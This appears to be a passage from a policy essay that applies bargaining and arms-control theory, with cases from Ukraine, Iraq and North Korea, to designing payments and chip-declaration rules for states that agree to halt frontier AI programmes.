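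Common rules have not ended arguments about money. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*, members asked a panel of experts to report on how much the fund would need for 2027–2029. The panel's estimates ranged from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to a record of a July 2026 meeting published by the Ozone Secretariat. In November members approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is between 41% and 58% of the panel's estimates. The amount agreed in 2023, just under $1 billion, had been the largest ever, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*.

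An AI fund could use similar rules for cancelled contracts, empty buildings and engineers who lost their jobs, since invoices and payrolls document those losses. But most of what a state with a serious AI programme gives up is future growth and power, which nobody can price from such records, so the fund might not be enough to persuade it to stop.

### When one state's price becomes the next one's demand

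Separate deals also affect each other. Suppose the payer negotiates with the four serious states one after another, and the first demands 25 although it would accept 10. If this were the only negotiation, the payer would do better to pay, since it would still gain 5. But if the other three then demanded and got 25 as well, the payer would gain only 20 in total. If it refused the first state, and the other three then settled for 10 each, it would gain 60.

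A generous deal with one state is therefore expensive, because others can cite it as a precedent, but the same risk makes a refusal easier to believe. Concern about precedent may be one reason the United States insisted that its food aid to North Korea was not payment for access to the tunnels.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argues that the longer states expect to live with an agreement, the more reason they have to hold out for better terms. A lasting agreement may be easier to enforce, but it will take longer to reach.

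An equal-treatment clause could shorten the delay. If any state got better terms, every existing member would get them too. If ten members each received 10, giving one of them an extra 1 would cost the payer 10 in total. A state that understood this would expect the payer to refuse a request for more. It would also have less reason to wait, because it could join now and still get any better terms agreed later.

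The clause can also prevent a worthwhile deal. Suppose an eleventh state appears whose restraint is worth 30 to the payer and whose price is 14. A separate deal would leave the payer 16 better off. With the clause, the payer would also have to give the other ten members 4 more each, bringing the total cost to 54, so the payer would refuse.

Trade agreements have long had an equal-treatment clause, the most-favoured-nation rule, which extends any tariff cut to all the other members. Verdier points out that the rule tempts countries to let others do the bargaining, so few deals get made. One solution is for every country to cut its tariffs by the same proportion, but this rewards countries that would have made the same cuts for less in return. A payer could also get round an equal-treatment clause by hiding an extra payment in an arms sale or a trade deal.

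The payer could also put states into tiers according to published criteria, such as national income or the number of chips they held on a past date. It could then give some states more without bargaining with any of them, and could tell a disappointed state which criterion it failed to meet. The criteria have to be hard to manipulate. Suppose states with at least 100 chips get 11 and all others get 3. Unless chips are counted as of a past date, a state with 95 could gain 8 by buying five more, which would cost only 0.3 at the earlier price of 0.06 each. National income is harder to manipulate, because no government would make its country poorer to qualify, but it does not indicate how dangerous an AI programme is.

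Payers may not want to be bound by the same criteria for every state. Verdier notes that international bodies give aid according to fixed, impersonal rules, whereas governments use their own aid to reward countries that are useful to them. At most about a third of all aid goes through international bodies.

### One seller and several payers

If several payers negotiate separately, a state may be able to charge each of them for the same restraint. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies how the owner of an object can earn the most from it when selling it to one buyer would harm others.

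Suppose a government has trained a powerful AI model, and a hostile state would pay 5 for it. The sale would do harm worth 12 to the United States and 8 to China. The government tells each of these two countries that it will sell the model unless that country pays. Both would rather pay than suffer the harm, so the government can collect almost 20 and sell nothing. Jehiel and colleagues show that an owner can charge each potential victim up to the value of its "worst fear". If every possible sale would do more harm to others than it is worth to the buyer, the owner earns most by selling nothing.

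The theory was developed with Ukraine in mind. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles, and one estimate put the cost of keeping a working arsenal at more than $5 billion a year. The United States had no use for the missiles but feared where they or their material might end up. In 1994 it gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid, $350 million for dismantling the weapons and another $200 million from President Clinton. Russia was believed to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. In total, Ukraine got roughly $1.8 billion for giving up weapons it could hardly afford to keep. This fits the theory, but the United States and Russia might have paid just as much to stop Ukraine from becoming a nuclear power.

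In such a case, the price depends on what the payers fear, not on what the owner would lose. A state can therefore raise its price by exaggerating other buyers' interest, which may be much cheaper than exaggerating its own programme.

If the United States refused to pay, the government would not want to carry out its threat to sell, because it would still earn more from China's 8 than from the hostile state's 5. The theory assumes that the owner can commit in advance to carrying out its threats. A government that cannot make that commitment may collect much less.

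The payers can exploit this weakness by negotiating together. If they refused to pay separately, the government's only alternative would be to sell the model for 5. It should then accept a joint offer of 6, which would save the payers 14. Jehiel and colleagues find that buyers who can compensate each other can usually do better by colluding, but that a seller who expects this can design an offer that tempts some of them to abandon the group. The United States and China might be easy to divide, since each could suspect the other of wanting the model for itself.

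The theory also assumes that the owner has one object and can sell it only once. Ukraine's missiles fit that assumption, because workers could take them apart while others watched. But a government could accept a payment of 6 for keeping a model private and later sell a copy. The payers could lower the price by acting together, but they would still need some assurance that the government was keeping the model private.

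### The states that need more

The main argument for separate deals is that a standard benefit may be too small for the states that matter most. The NPT's ordinary terms satisfied countries with little interest in a bomb but not those with dangerous neighbours. India asked the nuclear powers to disarm, which Verdier thinks was more than they were willing to give. An AI agreement that offered every state the same access to AI systems could likewise attract a hundred members and leave all the frontier programmes running.

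Separate negotiations would also take little effort compared with what is at stake. In Verdier's model, a payer offers standard terms because there are too many states to bargain with separately. Only a few countries are likely to have serious AI programmes, so a payer could easily negotiate with each. The better reason for standard terms in AI is that they give states nothing to gain by exaggerating. This matters most for countries with some chips and ambitious plans. It matters less for the United States and China, whose programmes are plainly real, although either could still overstate what it would lose by stopping.

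MIRI proposes giving every member access to shared computing clusters, and giving poorer members technical assistance and help with costs as well. Countries with very large numbers of advanced chips would get extra inducements, followed by sanctions if those failed. MIRI says it does not yet know exactly which incentives would apply. If the leading members decided the extra inducements case by case, a country with a modest number of chips would have a reason to buy more before the talks began.

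## Can a state advertise a programme and hide it from inspectors?

A state that sells restraint wants its programme to look large while the payer is setting the price, but small once inspectors start counting what it has to give up. A payer can sometimes use this conflict by basing both the payment and the amount the state must hand over on a single declaration.

### Four stages of a deal

Before talks begin, a serious state with, say, 100 chips gains by advertising its programme. It can show journalists around its data centre and hint that more chips are on order. The boast carries little risk because nobody is counting the chips yet.

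A state that has to declare what it owns has an incentive to list more if it is paid per chip, but to list less if the agreement only removes or limits what is listed, so that it can keep more.

During inspections, a state that submitted an inflated list needs real chips to show, and one that submitted a short list needs somewhere to hide the chips it left out. After the payer has paid, the state mostly wants to look inactive. But it may still want to look able to build, because in deals like Spaniel's, which pay every year, the money lasts only as long as it has that ability.

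North Korea exaggerated and hid different things at the same time. It declared only a fraction of its plutonium while charging for access to the empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri. Iraq tried to exaggerate and hide the same arsenal.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection, and kept sanctions in place, to be lifted once it disarmed. Saddam Hussein ordered his stocks destroyed that year but never let inspectors account for them fully. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes why disarming did not bring an end to the sanctions. Each new admission about past weapons made relief less likely, and so did continued denial. Hussein's government also had trouble controlling its own officials.

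Much of what outsiders know about Hussein's aims comes from a classified American military study. Its analysts questioned more than 110 Iraqi officials and officers and reviewed over 600 captured documents. Weintraub (2006), in *The Iraq war from Saddam's perspective (NYTimes)*, reprints a New York Times article about the study by Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor. By their account, Hussein wanted to cooperate with inspectors but leave some doubt about whether Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction, to deter Iran and his enemies at home. General Hamdani, one of his commanders, later called this "deterrence by doubt". Hussein feared an uprising or a coup more than an American invasion, because he thought Washington would decide that invading was not worth it.

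Doubt about Iraq's weapons extended to Saddam Hussein's own side. In December 2002 he told his top commanders that Iraq had no unconventional weapons. Many of them had been counting on hidden stocks of gas or germs, and morale plummeted. Hamdani seems to have been better informed, since he told Frontline's *The Invasion of Iraq* that he had known for certain there were none to use. The minister in charge of military industry thought he knew everything the government was hiding, but American officials sounded so sure that he began to wonder whether Iraq had weapons he didn't know about.

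American intelligence agencies concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could assemble a weapon by the end of the decade. They also thought it had biological weapons, according to *Case Study*, a chapter on Iraq by the commission that later reviewed their work. These judgements were wrong, and after the invasion searchers found no active programmes and no usable stockpile, only chemical munitions left over from before 1991.

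By early 2003 Hussein was trying to pass inspection. He ordered officials to give inspectors the access they wanted and to clear suspected sites of any remains of the old programmes. American intelligence detected this clean-up, and in February Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. Iraq had made that reading easier, because its declarations were old and had gaps, and it would not let its scientists leave the country for interviews.

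Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, later wrote that the Iraqis had become "almost frantic" in handing over material and finding people to interview. Spaniel uses this to argue that uncertainty cannot explain the war. In his account, Hussein opened up once 100,000 American troops had arrived in Kuwait, and the Bush administration ignored him. Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix's reports at the time were much more ambiguous than his memoirs. They add that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programme, it would still have doubted that it would detect the next one.

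Hussein's rule collapsed about three weeks after the invasion began, but ambiguity about his weapons may not have been the only cause. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into a security school, which attributes the decision to fear of Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which attributes it to a desire to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, a full accounting in the 1990s might have deprived Washington of its best public argument without preventing the invasion.

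Hussein's motives are also uncertain. After his capture, he told American interrogators that he had not wanted to look weak to Iran, which supports Hamdani's phrase. But in the 1990s inspectors were also investigating the security agencies that protected him from assassins and coups, so he had reason to keep them out of the agencies' buildings even if he did not want to bluff. Inspectors who were refused entry could not have told which reason applied.

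### When doubt replaces weapons

*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state in a position much like Iraq's, with one adversary that would attack if the state were weak and another that would attack if it were becoming strong. The state may do best to reveal nothing, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, argue that ambiguity can sometimes benefit the other side too. In their model, a small power can pay to develop weapons, and a big power then decides whether to attack. The big power's leader may be a dove who never attacks, a hawk who always attacks, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed. If inspectors reveal everything, the small power arms to deter opportunists. It has less need of real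 weapons if nobody knows what it has, because the doubt protects it.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the big power is never a hawk and is equally likely to be a dove or an opportunist. The small power loses 1.6 by trying to arm, and the attempt works four times in five. It loses 10 from an attack if it is unarmed and 2 if it is armed. An opportunist gains 3 by attacking an unarmed state and loses 8 by attacking an armed one. The big power loses 2 if it leaves an armed state alone.

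With inspections, an unarmed state has an even chance of being attacked, which gives it an expected loss of 5. If it tries to arm, its expected loss is only 2.6, including the risk of failure, so it always tries.

Without inspections, an opportunist will attack only if the chance that the state is armed is below one in three. The state therefore cannot stay unarmed all the time, but it can arm much less often than before.

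| | With inspections | With ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| State tries to arm | 100% | 42% |
| State is armed | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of an attack | 10% | 25% |
| State's average loss | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Average loss to a big power led by an opportunist | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Average loss to a big power led by a dove | 1.6 | 0.67 |

Everyone is better off with ambiguity, some slightly and some considerably, even though attacks are more common and a third of them hit an armed state by mistake. With some other numbers, these mistaken attacks leave the small power worse off.

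In the full model, a state that has succeeded in arming keeps quiet, even though showing its weapons would end the doubt about whether it has them. It does so because a few small powers are reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists, and the big power may take a display as a sign that it is facing one of them and attack.

Ambiguity helps the big power only when arming is moderately expensive. If weapons cost too much, the small power would not build them even under inspection, and if they are cheap, it will probably build them either way. Demanding inspections can also backfire. Doves and hawks have already made up their minds, so inspection results are most useful to opportunistic leaders. A small power that hears the demand can therefore infer that it is dealing with an opportunist, and it arms in response.

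Benson and Wen also found that inspections can lead more states to build, but the states in their model build to sell, while those in Baliga and Sjöström's build for protection. It is doubtful that a hidden AI programme protects a country in the same way as a hidden weapon. Governments have long feared that an enemy might have a secret bomb, but there is no known case of a government calling off an attack because its enemy might have a secret AI model. Without that protection, a state would keep its AI programme ambiguous mainly to raise the price it could get for restraint.

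### Why a strong state may look weak

In October and November 1950, China moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They marched at night and hid by day, and officers had permission to shoot anyone who moved when aircraft passed over. American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese volunteers, launched an offensive to end the war by Christmas, and were badly defeated.

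China had wanted to deter the Americans from advancing, and a visible army might have done that. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) explains why a strong state might hide evidence that could get it a better deal. The state also has to consider what happens if no deal is reached, because an opponent that recognises its strength may concede more but will also prepare better for war.

Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100. A war is worth 85 to the strong state if its opponent is unprepared and 65 if its opponent is prepared. The strong state can make one of two demands.

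| | Demand 85 | Demand 60, as a weak state would |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the opponent refuses | 75% | 40% |
| Does the opponent prepare for war? | Yes | No |
| Strong state's average result | 0.25 × 85 + 0.75 × 65 = 70 | 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 85 = 70 |

The two demands are worth the same to the strong state, so it will sometimes make the small one. These numbers are invented, but they meet the conditions of Slantchev's model, in which the opponent expects such feints and allows for them. If surprise becomes more valuable to the strong state, it feigns weakness less often, because the opponent has more to fear from being caught unprepared and starts preparing even when it thinks the other side is probably weak.

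A payer can therefore infer little from a state's silence. A state that has shown no data centre and asked for little may be pretending and have nothing to show. It may also have a serious programme but expect the talks to fail, and not want anyone to know which buildings to attack or which chip shipments to stop.

### Looking dangerous enough to attack

Slantchev's strong state hides because an attack is a real possibility, and the same danger limits boasting. If a pretender in the running example gets paid 10, it gains 8. Suppose its claims might instead provoke an attack that would leave it 32 worse off. Boasting is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds one in five, since 0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32. A pretender can lose far more in an attack than a nearly empty data centre, as Hussein lost his government even though he had no weapons of mass destruction.

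*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this danger for the United States. Some writers believe that the first country with AI better than humans at most tasks could dominate all the others indefinitely. Patell and Guest are unsure whether this is possible, but they point out that rivals might attack just because they believed it. They propose that the United States show convincingly that it would not use such AI to threaten other countries' survival.

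They note that rivals might hesitate to start a war because they doubt that AI could give anyone such dominance, that the United States is close to having it, or that the United States would use it against them. A state that exaggerates its programme for payment is trying to remove the doubt about how close it is. If it also threatens to go ahead unless it is paid, it weakens the doubt about its intentions.

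Estimates of the risk of preventive conflict vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) at the high end and Burdette and colleagues (2025) at the low end. Nobody has yet fought a war to stop an AI programme, so there is little evidence to settle the matter. The risk is probably small for a middling country, because few governments would believe it was about to dominate the world. It would be greater for a state near the frontier, which also has the most restraint to sell.

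A government may also be unable to control how dangerous it looks. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power, although a private company had built it. A company that exaggerates its models' abilities to impress investors could therefore make its government a target.

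### One declaration for payment and surrender

In most economic models of hidden information, the seller always gains by exaggerating in the same direction. *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Sappington and Lewis, 1989) studies a case where the seller can be tempted to exaggerate in either direction. *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models* (Aguirre and Beitia, 2014) summarises the earlier paper's example of a regulated firm that knows its costs better than the regulator does. A firm with a high cost per unit has low fixed costs, and vice versa. If the firm overstates its cost per unit to get a higher price, it also implies that its fixed costs are low, which gives the regulator a reason to cover less of them.

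A payer can create a similar conflict by paying a state for each chip it declares and then requiring it to hand over exactly that number. Suppose a serious state has 100 chips and the payer offers 0.11 for each.

| Chips declared | Payment | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.8 | Hand over 80 and keep 20 hidden |
| 100 | 11 | Hand over everything |
| 120 | 13.2 | Hand over everything and find 20 more |

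A state that overstates its chip count earns 2.2 more but has to obtain 20 chips, while one that understates it keeps 20 chips but forfeits 2.2. Both lies have a downside for the state, even if the payer doesn't know how many chips it really has.

The rule works only if the price per chip is above what a hidden chip is worth to the state and below what a new chip would cost it. If new chips cost 0.06, the state can buy 20 for 1.2 and make a profit of 1. If a hidden chip is worth 0.15, the state does better by hiding it. In an open market there may be no price that meets both conditions, because a chip is worth at least its resale price, which is usually close to the price of a new one. Export controls or a cut-off date would again make buying new chips unprofitable.

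In Sappington and Lewis's solution, the incentives cancel out for a firm somewhere in the middle, which earns no information rent, while firms towards either end still earn some. The regulator offers the same terms to a range of firms around the middle, so it never learns which of them it is dealing with. Under this solution, someone paying for AI restraint might have to accept some uncertainty about medium-sized programmes in return for paying less.

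### When hiding still wins

If the state's 100 chips are together worth 10 to it, 20 of them might be worth 2. Hiding those 20 would then leave the state 0.2 worse off, even if nobody ever found them. But the hidden chips could be worth much more than 2, because once every other state has stopped, the last secret programme may have no competitors.

Inspectors reduce that value. Let v be the value of the 20 chips if they stay hidden, d the chance that inspectors find them, and F the penalty in addition to losing the chips. The state's gain from hiding is

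(1 − d)v − dF − 2.2

so hiding stops being worthwhile once d exceeds (v − 2.2)/(v + F). The harshest penalty available to the payer may be to withhold the 8.8 it owes for the other chips.

| Value of the 20 hidden chips | Gain from hiding if never caught | Chance of detection needed if the state loses only the chips | Chance needed if it also loses its payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | None | None |
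| 3 | 0.8 | 27% | 7% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 78% | 41% |

The threat to withhold payment is strong only while the payer still has the money. If the payer had already handed over half of the 8.8 and could not get it back, it would need a 54% chance of detection in the last case instead of 41%. The payer therefore has a reason to pay in instalments, but a state that worries the payer will default will want the money early.

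Heavy penalties can also discourage a state that has already lied from correcting its declaration. Iraq had little reason to correct its old declarations when each correction counted against it. A payer could let a state add forgotten or hidden chips to its list during the first year without a penalty. To keep states from hiding chips until inspectors were close to finding them, the payer could offer less for late additions, perhaps 0.05 a chip instead of 0.11. The state in the second row of the table, whose hidden chips are worth 3, could then declare them and receive 1 if it came to expect inspectors to find them.

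### Secrets that a state can sell and keep

Single declarations suit chips because a state that hands over a chip no longer has it, whereas it can keep copies of models and training methods. If the payer paid for those too, the state could declare everything it had, and perhaps some worthless methods, without giving anything up, so nothing would discourage it from exaggerating. A payer that wants the temptations to exaggerate and to hide to offset each other should therefore pay only for hardware.

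Methods still affect the bargain, because they determine how much a hidden chip can do. The last row of the table describes a state whose methods are so good that 20 chips can run its whole programme. It forfeits 2.2 to keep something worth 10. Other states may reach the same position later. At the pace of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, in about a year and a half 20 chips could do the work of today's 100. A declaration that was honest because hiding wasn't worthwhile would still be honest then, but a state making a new one would have more reason to lie.

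Small stocks are also easier to hide. If each chip in the example stands for 1,000 real H100s, a state could divide its 20,000 among three sites, each too small for satellites to find reliably. Inspectors would have to rely more on sales records, electricity bills and informants, and might struggle to reach a 41% chance of detection, let alone 78%.

The rule is still useful if a state has secret methods, since the state needs chips to run them. But secret methods force the payer to keep raising either the chance of detection or the amount a cheat would lose. The payer can raise that amount, for example, by holding back a larger share of the money for the later years, when a hidden chip can do more.

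Secrecy also gives honest states a reason to obstruct inspectors. A government might block access to a data centre because it contains undeclared chips, or because its companies fear that inspectors will copy their code. It could want to protect the site, as Hussein did his security agencies, whether or not it held anything forbidden. If the agreement let inspectors count chips and check serial numbers without reading any code, a state would find it harder to justify refusing access. But without reading the code, inspectors would not learn how much a few hidden chips could do.
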